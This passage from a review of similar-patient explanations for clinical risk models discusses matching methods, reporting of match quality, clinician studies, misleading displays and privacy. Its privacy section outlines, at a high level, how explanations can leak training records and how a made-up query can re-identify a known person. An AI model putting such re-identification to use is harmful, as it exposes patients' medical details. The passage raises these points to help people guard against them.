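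One of the ten, aged 59, closely matched the query patient on HbA1c (10.1% against 10.0%) and on the time since each diagnosis, and these similarities outweighed an age gap of 19 years. The doctor used this patient's success with insulin as a reason for the younger man to start it. The doctor could equally have chosen a neighbour who did badly, so the story adds little to the evidence.

Fang and colleagues suggest that methods like theirs may need less scrutiny than other risk models, because they report what happened to similar patients instead of predicting what will happen to this one. That is hard to accept, because the doctor used the figure to influence a treatment decision, and the figure depends on a definition of similarity that other clinicians might have set differently.

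The system shows outcomes and involves no separate black box. A clinic could turn it into a consistency check by running the support vector machine on the query patient and on the same ten neighbours. The clinic would need to leave out any neighbours used to train the support vector machine, or at least treat their scores with caution.

### Neighbours from a neural network

A search can compare shorter summaries learned by a neural network instead of long lists of features. Trottet, Allam and colleagues (2024) did this with a Swiss arthritis register in *Explainable deep learning for disease activity prediction in chronic inflammatory joint diseases*. After discarding patients with too little information, they had 10,589 patients and 79,872 sets of clinical measurements. Their network has separate parts for clinical visits, medicines and patients' own reports, each able to handle a history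 of any length. It combines the outputs of these parts with basic details such as sex into one list of numbers, called a representation or embedding, from which it predicts the patient's next disease score.

The researchers then found the 50 nearest representations for each test patient and averaged the disease scores that followed. The table gives the mean squared error for two scores, one used mainly for arthritis of the spine and the other for rheumatoid arthritis.

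| Prediction from | Spinal arthritis score | Rheumatoid arthritis score |
|---|---|---|
| 50 neighbours by representation | 0.506 | 0.966 |
| 50 neighbours by raw features | 0.681 | 1.218 |
| Randomly chosen patients | 0.915 | 1.863 |
| The network itself | 0.510 | 0.965 |

The neighbours matched on learned representations predicted outcomes much better than those matched on raw features, and as well as the network did. But they are a poor choice for checking the network's consistency, because patients with similar representations get similar outputs almost automatically.

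Trottet and colleagues also measured which features the neighbours shared, a check that would be useful in other studies. The average gap between a patient's disease score and the neighbours' average was about a quarter of a standard deviation. For body weight, it was 0.76 standard deviations. Randomly chosen neighbours would typically give a gap of about 0.8 for a normally distributed feature, so weight had almost no influence on the matching. Men made up 29% of the data and 46% of male patients' neighbours, so a typical man was matched mostly with women. That may be reasonable for predicting disease activity, but a doctor who sees only the words "50 similar patients" would not guess it. The 50 matches may also represent fewer than 50 people, because each patient can contribute several representations from different dates.

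More recent work has found other weaknesses in learned similarity. *A Correspondence Score for Validating Learned Patient Representations in Clinical Tabular Data* (2026) warns that a network can distort the similarities between patients without losing accuracy on the task it was trained for. The distortions affect any search that uses the same representations. *GICDM* (2026) examined several widely used image representations and found hubs in all of them. Even in the least affected, the most popular 1% of images appeared more than four times as often as average, and 10% of images appeared in no list of five neighbours. According to *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026), such hubs can turn up in the results of many unrelated searches.

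Counting shared medical concepts can work better than comparing a network's representations of patients. *Trajectory-Aware Clinical Risk Prediction via Severity-Grounded Knowledge Graphs and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compared three ways of finding similar patients to help predict death and readmission. One used a network's representation of the whole history. The other two divided the number of medical concepts two patients share by the number that either has. If two patients have ten different concepts in total and share four, their similarity is 0.4. Counting concepts from the last two visits worked best for both predictions and was about 19% faster than using the representation. The paper's explanation is that related concepts can carry very different risks. Sepsis and septic shock are close in meaning, but septic shock is much more deadly.

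The same concern applies to searches of free text. *Computing patient similarity based on unstructured clinical notes* (Zelina et al., 2026) turns each part of a patient's notes into numbers, stacks them into a table and compares the tables. Three clinical experts assessed the results, a sensible precaution when no one can list the matching features. *MED-COPILOT* (2026), a medical assistant, combines text similarity with keywords such as diagnoses, so that an important word counts even if the notes are otherwise alike. However, half of its 36,000 cases are simulated patients, who can't provide real outcomes, and a model's outputs on them have the same limitations as on any other constructed case.

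### Too few features or too many

A search that matches on few features finds plenty of neighbours, but they may differ from the query case in ways that matter. When there are many features to match, the search either returns nobody or lists the nearest patients even though they aren't comparable. Fang and colleagues suggest dealing with unusual patients by searching a dataset that is as large and as detailed as possible. More patients would help, but extra features make matches harder to find if they are included in the distance calculation.

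One compromise is to show the full records but match on only a few features. Kim and Dubin (2026), in *A New Trained Supervised Method for Calculating Patient Similarity*, select those features automatically. Their method fits a regression to patients' outcomes and gives unhelpful features a weight of zero. For each new patient, it uses the remaining features to find similar patients and trains a separate model on them. On intensive-care data, this ranked patients by risk substantially better than equal weights did. The predicted probabilities were slightly less well calibrated, but overall error fell. However, the smallest group of similar patients they considered in their simulations was 10% of the training data, so the method's success doesn't show that any patient had close matches.

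*Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* measures similarity by the angle between two patients' lists of numbers. Kim and Dubin illustrate a drawback of this measure, under which (1, 2, 0) is more similar to (0, 1, 0) than to (1, 2, 2), with scores of 0.89 and 0.75. Yet (1, 2, 0) shares two of its three values with (1, 2, 2) and only one with (0, 1, 0). An ordinary distance is easier to justify to a doctor.

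A long list of features has another disadvantage, which is that it can excuse anything. Räz (2023), in *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness*, shows this for the rule that similar people must get similar outputs. Suppose the features are detailed enough to identify each person, as a DNA sequence would be, and the distance between any two different people is 1. If outputs run from 0 to 1, no two of them can differ by more than 1, so

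$$|f(p)-f(q)|\le 1=d(p,q)$$

for every pair of people and every possible model. The rule then permits a model to treat each person in any way at all. At the opposite extreme, if the features cannot distinguish anyone from anyone else, the rule forces the model to treat everybody the same.

This distance is artificial, but Räz argues that the problem is more general and depends on how much weight the distance gives to features that set individuals apart. Distance concentration tends to cause the same problem with ordinary distances, because everyone ends up roughly equally far from everyone else. With 69 evenly spread features, each scaled from 0 to 1, two random patients are about 3.4 apart and practically no pair is within 1, so almost every pair would satisfy the inequality $|f(p)-f(q)|\le d(p,q)$ whatever the model predicted.

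A consistency score based on the five nearest neighbours avoids this loophole because it ignores the distances. But a supplier can still use the argument informally. When two similar patients get very different scores, it can always find a difference between them, such as a postcode or a slightly higher sodium level. Dwork and colleagues, who proposed the rule, wanted the distance to be open to public discussion, and that is the best defence here too. The hospital should fix the matching features before anyone sees the outputs. If the supplier then cites another feature, it should have to show that the feature caused the gap and that there is a medical reason for it.

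### What to report

The review *Uncovering the Understanding of the Concept of Patient Similarity in Cancer Research* found that researchers have no single measure of similarity and define it according to their aims, methods and data. A display of "similar patients" therefore needs to state the matching features and weights, how it handles missing values, and which hospital and years the reference set covers. It should also show how good the matches are. The invented report below compares two patients, using six matching features and five neighbours.

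| | 71-year-old with pneumonia | 24-year-old with a rare lung disease |
|---|---|---|
| Patients within the chosen radius of 1.0 | 40 | 0 |
| Distance to the nearest neighbour | 0.2 | 2.1 |
| Distance to the furthest of the five | 0.5 | 2.6 |
| Median distance to the whole reference set | 3.1 | 3.3 |
| Filled-in values among the neighbours' features | 1 of 30 | 11 of 30 |

The distance to the furthest neighbour is more informative than the distance to the nearest, since the nearest can be a good match even when the other four are bad. A distance means little alone, so the report compares it with the median. The woman's fifth neighbour is at 16% of the median distance and the man's is at 79%, so his neighbours are not much closer to him than a typical patient is. The display should also list the differences in ordinary units, because a doctor can judge a difference of 19 years more easily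 than a distance of 0.5.

The key figure for the model as a whole is coverage, the share of patients with enough neighbours within the radius for a meaningful check. An average consistency score should include only those patients, since isolated cases can otherwise count as passes. Coverage should also be broken down by group, because an overall figure of 85% could combine 95% for patients with up to three long-term illnesses and 40% for those with four or more. *Prediction of Oswestry Disability Index and Numeric Rating Scale scores*, a study of back surgery, made a similar comparison and found that the 50 most similar past cases were about equally close to the query patient across patient groups defined by age, education, native language and sex.

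*Choosing ℓp norms in high-dimensional spaces based on hub analysis* defines a hub as a case that appears in at least twice the expected number of neighbour lists, so with five neighbours per case the threshold is ten lists. If a hub has an unusual output, the hospital should recalculate the affected residuals without that hub.

A search should also be able to return no matches. *PACE-RAG* (2026), a system that recommends drugs, retrieves at most seven past records for each query and accepts only those with a similarity of at least 0.9, so it may return none. Setting a minimum similarity is sound, although this threshold applies to text, and similar text doesn't guarantee that the patients are medically alike. Fang and colleagues likewise say that a system should flag patients for whom it can't find enough similar cases.

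## How clinicians and other users read similar cases

The explanations clinicians like may not be the ones that improve their decisions, so studies of what they want should be kept separate from studies of how well they judge.

### What clinicians ask for

Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019), in *What Clinicians Want*, interviewed ten clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto, six from intensive care and four from the emergency department. The intensive-care staff imagined a tool that warned of an imminent cardiac arrest they had not suspected, and the emergency staff imagined one that gave a high-risk score to a patient who looked well. The clinicians thought being shown similar patients could help with a diagnosis, but the idea did not appeal to them in settings like their own, where time is short. They repeatedly asked to see the features behind a prediction so they could compare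 them with their own judgement.

The clinicians also questioned what "similar" meant, since two patients can reach the same outcome in very different ways. Some wanted to know what doctors had done for similar patients and how well it had worked, which a consistency check can't show. All ten already knew about machine-learning tools, so other clinicians may want different things.

The intensive-care survey *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction* showed 32 participants, 25 of them nurses, four kinds of explanation for a model that predicts death in hospital from a patient's admission notes. One kind showed three similar past patients, two highlighted words in the notes, and the fourth gave reasons written by a language model. Participants were more likely to say that their trust increased with similar patients or written reasons than with highlighted words. But they ranked similar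 patients last for use in practice, perhaps because few nurses have time to read about them. Seven participants described clinical uses for similar patients, such as planning treatment, while 14 wanted better explanations, for example with patients whose main complaints matched more closely.

*Improving Explainability and Integrability of Medical AI*, a systematic review, also lists similar cases among the things health professionals want. But of the 12 studies it cites on explaining individual predictions, 11 stressed the features behind the prediction.

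In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026), 39 nurses and physicians saw three kinds of explanation for warnings that a patient was deteriorating: attribution, counterfactual (changes to the record that would lower the risk below a cut-off) and rule-based (conditions that are enough to produce the warning). The study did not include similar-case explanations. Participants rated whether each explanation increased their trust, from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree). The averages were 0.54 for attribution, 0.37 for counterfactuals and 0.30 for rules. An expert had checked that all five patients seemed to be at high risk, so the results don't show whether the explanations would also increase trust in a false alarm.

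Shulha, Hovdebo and colleagues (2024) report the request closest to a consistency check in *Integrating Explainable Machine Learning in Clinical Decision Support Systems*. They built a prototype that scores the severity of covid-19 from chest X-rays. All the physicians who tried it liked seeing several X-rays side by side, which helped them judge whether the tool was identifying signs of disease consistently. But the X-rays came from the same patient at different times, so a change in score could also reflect a change in the disease.

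### Helping people notice mistakes

Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, tested whether a different choice of examples helps people spot a model's errors. The model was a neural network that reads handwritten numerals in Kannada, a script used in southern India. Their method chooses examples in five steps:

1. For each numeral, run LIME on 1,000 training images and keep the regions that often matter to the network.
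2. Blank out each region and discard those that have little effect on the network's confidence.
3. Group the remaining regions by shape and keep up to seven distinct ones.
4. Build a typical image of the numeral from the median value of each pixel.
5. Among training images of the numeral the network predicted, show the three that are closest to the typical image in the chosen regions.

If $P$ is the typical image, $N$ a candidate example and $M^i$ a mask that keeps only region $i$, the method picks the candidates with the lowest

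$$L(N)=\sum_{i=1}^{7}\lVert M^i\odot(N-P)\rVert^2$$

The query image doesn't appear in this formula and affects the choice of examples only through the network's prediction. So if the method ranks every training image of the predicted numeral, all images that the network classifies as a 4 get the same three examples. These are typical cases of the class rather than neighbours of the query.

Ford and Keane recruited 98 native English speakers online. Each saw 36 images, half of which the network had misclassified, and rated how correct each prediction was on a five-point scale. One group saw the typical examples and the other saw ordinary nearest neighbours. The distances in the table come from a separate analysis of 100 images.

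| Measure | Typical examples | Ordinary neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of wrong predictions | 2.49 | 2.83 |
| Rating of correct predictions | 4.33 | 4.35 |
| Correct judgements | 70% | 65% |
| Incorrect judgements | 17% | 21% |
| Seconds per image | 12.93 | 15.68 |
| Distance from the query | 6.87 | 4.92 |
| Distance from the typical image | 4.14 | 5.55 |

People who saw typical examples were more sceptical of wrong predictions, no less confident in correct ones, and faster. The improvement was modest, since both groups' average ratings of wrong predictions were only slightly below the middle of the scale. Both groups saw examples, so the experiment can't show whether ordinary neighbours are better than no examples.

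The better examples were farther from the query, and neither group could check consistency, because both methods drew examples only from the predicted class. The improvement probably came from participants noticing that the query didn't look like a typical 4. A doctor could similarly compare a supposedly low-risk patient with three typical low-risk patients. If those three are healthy 40-year-olds and she is 71 and short of breath, the prediction looks doubtful, but the doctor still doesn't know how the model scores other patients like her.

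The two groups did not differ significantly in how much they trusted the system or how helpful they found the examples, so asking them which method they liked would not have revealed the improvement.

### Accuracy and time in radiology

Trials with radiologists offer more direct evidence about similar cases. Rumberger, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Content-based image retrieval assists radiologists in diagnosing eye and orbital mass lesions*, tested a tool that finds past scans resembling the current one and shows their confirmed diagnoses. At a Berlin hospital, 36 radiologists each diagnosed eight patients from MRI scans, four with the tool and four without. They could use websites and other references throughout. Accuracy was 73.6% with the tool available and 63.2% without it, and the difference was only just statistically significant. Average reading time was almost the same, at 257 and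 260 seconds respectively.

The paper also reports larger benefits when it groups readings by the references radiologists chose to use. Those who used only the tool were right 70.6% of the time and took 236 seconds, compared with 55.9% and 334 seconds for those who used only other references. This comparison probably overstates the tool's benefit, because radiologists must have used it on some easy cases too. The share of readings in which they looked nothing up, mostly because they recognised the disease at once, was 30% without access to the tool but only 8% with it. Comparing all readings with and without access to the tool avoids this problem.

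Accuracy rose in 21 of the 48 cases and fell in nine. In three of those nine, two of three radiologists were right without the tool and none of three with it. With so few readers per case, some of these drops may be due to chance. Similar scans with the wrong diagnosis could also have misled the readers, but Rumberger and colleagues did not test for this.

Böttcher, van Assen and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of a content-based image retrieval system for radiologists in high-resolution CT*, ran a much smaller test, in which two trainee radiologists read 14 lung scans without retrieval and again six weeks later with it. They made 10 correct diagnoses out of 28 the first time (35.7%) and 13 the second (46.4%). All the improvement came from one trainee. The 53.6% reported in the paper's abstract comes from different scans, on which retrieval was optional. Median time per scan fell from 166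 to 145 seconds, which was not a significant change. The trainees spent less time examining the scan and more time looking things up.

Earlier lung studies that Rumberger and colleagues cite also had mixed results for reading time. In one, retrieval lengthened reading by 22% at first and by 7% once readers were used to it, while in another it shortened reading by 31%.

These results support the Toronto clinicians' view that similar patients can help with diagnosis. They don't show that similar patients help doctors check a model, because the radiologists saw confirmed diagnoses and had no separate prediction to accept or reject.

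### Reliance on wrong advice

A good explanation should make people more likely to accept correct predictions and reject wrong ones. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies involving clinicians and found that only six explicitly tested safety, for instance by including wrong predictions to see whether clinicians would accept them. Two of the six found a benefit, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results.

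One of the two studies that found a benefit used similar cases. Its 16 readers saw these cases instead of highlighted regions of the image, and their accuracy rose from 78.8% to 80.9%. In the study with mixed results, six clinicians saw explanations that included typical examples of a class and became more confident in both correct and incorrect predictions.

Ud Din and colleagues conclude that explanations based on examples have the most consistently positive results. However, their category includes counterfactuals, and the strongest study in it tested computer-generated counterfactual images on 118 people who were not medical experts. This provides little evidence about the effect of showing doctors real patients. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* covers explanations of all kinds and includes 13 studies that measured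 performance. Explanations improved performance in five, made no difference in six and worsened it in two.

Supporting evidence can make bad advice more persuasive. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) tested 46 physicians who answered medical questions alone and then with a language model's advice. When they had been wrong and the advice was right, they adopted it 77% of the time if it came with a supporting citation and 34% of the time otherwise. But when they had been right and the advice was wrong, a supporting citation reduced the share who resisted it from 92% to 35%. The physicians themselves judged whether a citation supported the advice, so some may have seen support because they already agreed. Even so, showing a real patient beside a prediction could have the same effect, especially if the display includes only patients who seem to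 confirm the prediction.

### How a display can mislead

The intensive-care survey used such a display, which showed the three most similar patients whose recorded outcome matched the model's prediction. Suppose that 16 of a patient's 20 nearest neighbours survived and four died. The screen would show three survivors if the model predicted survival and three patients who died if it predicted death, so either prediction would get unanimous support. Only about 10% of the patients in the training data died, so three patients picked at random would all have died roughly once in 900 times. A nurse who didn't know how the system chose its examples could easily take three deaths as strong evidence for the model's prediction.

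A ranked list also doesn't show how close the matches are, so good and poor matches look the same under the heading "five similar patients". Colour can add to the confusion. In the survey, the system highlighted medical terms in orange if both patients' notes contained them and in blue if not. One participant pointed out that inconsistent wording, such as "cardiac arrest" in one note and "PEA arrest" (a type of cardiac arrest) in another, could prevent the system from finding similar patients. Another complained about highlighted medicines that had no bearing on the outcome.

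Participants in both the survey and Ford and Keane's experiment saw three examples, which is very few for a consistency check. A short list also gives each case too much influence, as when the doctor in the Singapore prototype recommended insulin because it had worked for one neighbour.

The reference set can exclude the right answer. The software that Böttcher and colleagues tested searches more than 800 scans covering 78 lung diagnoses, but the set includes no normal scans, so a radiologist who submits a scan of a healthy lung will get a list of diseases.

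The most serious misreading is to mistake the model's outputs for patients' actual outcomes. "All five similar patients were low-risk" could mean that the model gave them low scores or that they did well. A doctor who made this mistake in the first pneumonia example would overlook the deaths of three low-scoring neighbours.

Designers can blur this distinction without meaning to. Schoonderwoerd, Jorritsma and colleagues (2021), in *Human-centered XAI*, designed a screen for paediatricians that draws each similar case as a line across several features. They say it is meant to show how similar cases were classified, but they call the labels on those cases "diagnoses", so a paediatrician might reasonably assume that a doctor had made them.

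Asking users whether a display is clear won't reliably reveal such mistakes. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study in which 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they understood a model's explanations. A better test is to show users a neighbour's score and ask what happened to that patient. The correct answer is that they can't tell from the score.

### What the neighbours give up

Every row in a similar-case explanation describes a real patient, who may be identifiable even without a name. In 2000, Latanya Sweeney estimated that date of birth, sex and five-digit postcode could together identify 87% of Americans. Rumberger and colleagues anonymised their scans and did not need the patients' consent because the study used past cases. Written records are harder to anonymise than eye scans. The admission notes in the intensive-care survey had no names, but such notes can include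 a patient's family and social history.

Explanations that show training records can expose much of a dataset. In 2019, Reza Shokri, Martin Strobel and Yair Zick found that an attacker could reconstruct significant parts of the training data from explanations that reveal the most influential records for each prediction. Minorities and unusual cases were more vulnerable. Similar-case explanations select records by similarity instead of influence, but an attacker could exploit them in much the same way. If each search returns five patients, 2,000 searches could in principle reveal a reference set of 10,000.

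A user may be able to find a particular person with a single search. Someone who knows a colleague's age, sex and main illness can enter those details as a made-up query case. If the colleague is in the reference set, the closest match may well be them, and the screen will show the rest of their details. This matters much more when hospitals share a reference set or patients can use the tool themselves than when the user is a doctor who is already allowed to open the hospital's records.

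Leaving out exact values helps only if the display doesn't reveal them indirectly. If the patient is 71, "two years older than your patient" reveals that the neighbour is 73. An age band of 70 to 74 reveals less, and the search can still use exact ages. Checking consistency doesn't require the neighbours' outcomes, so the display can leave them out unless the doctor has a separate reason to see them.

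Counts reveal less than individual records, but they aren't always safe. If a hospital has four patients with a rare disease and the screen shows that all four died, anyone who knows one of them learns that this patient died. Showing the records of patients with rare diseases carries the most risk, and it also gives the least useful comparison because these patients are the hardest to match.

### Rules for a better display

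None of the studies above tested a complete display of this kind, so the following rules are inferences from the evidence and from the ways displays mislead.

1. **Include every close match in the summary, whatever its output or outcome.** If there is room for only five patients, choose the nearest five and give the range of scores for the rest.
2. **Name the source of each number.** Use headings such as "Model's score" and "What happened to the patient", and avoid "high-risk patient", which could mean either.
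3. **Show how good the matches are.** The display needs the distances and differences recommended in the previous section, with bands instead of exact values where privacy requires them.
4. **Keep typical cases separate.** They may help users notice a wrong prediction, as in Ford and Keane's experiment, but a typical low-risk patient is not a neighbour.
5. **Let doctors change the definition of similarity, but show the standard result first.** Schoonderwoerd and colleagues' design lets users widen or narrow the range for each feature. This is useful when a doctor thinks a match is poor, but it also lets someone adjust the ranges until the neighbours agree.
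6. **Interrupt only for large disagreements.** The Toronto clinicians were short of time and worried about too many alarms. A hospital that makes 200 predictions a day could run every check in the background and alert a doctor only to the most unusual 4%, or about eight a day. It should also set a minimum gap.
7. **Start with a summary.** In Brown and colleagues' study, 30 of 39 clinicians preferred a short list of the most important features to a complete one. Individual records can stay behind a button, which also limits how many patients' details appear on the screen.
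8. **Test the display on wrong predictions.** The test should measure how often doctors reject wrong predictions, how often they wrongly reject correct ones, and how long they take, compared with doctors who see the prediction alone.

For the woman with pneumonia whom the model scored at 55%, the opening message could be: "The model gives this patient a 55% risk of dying within 28 days. It gave 40 closely matched past patients risks between 4% and 14%. These are the model's scores and do not show what happened to those patients."
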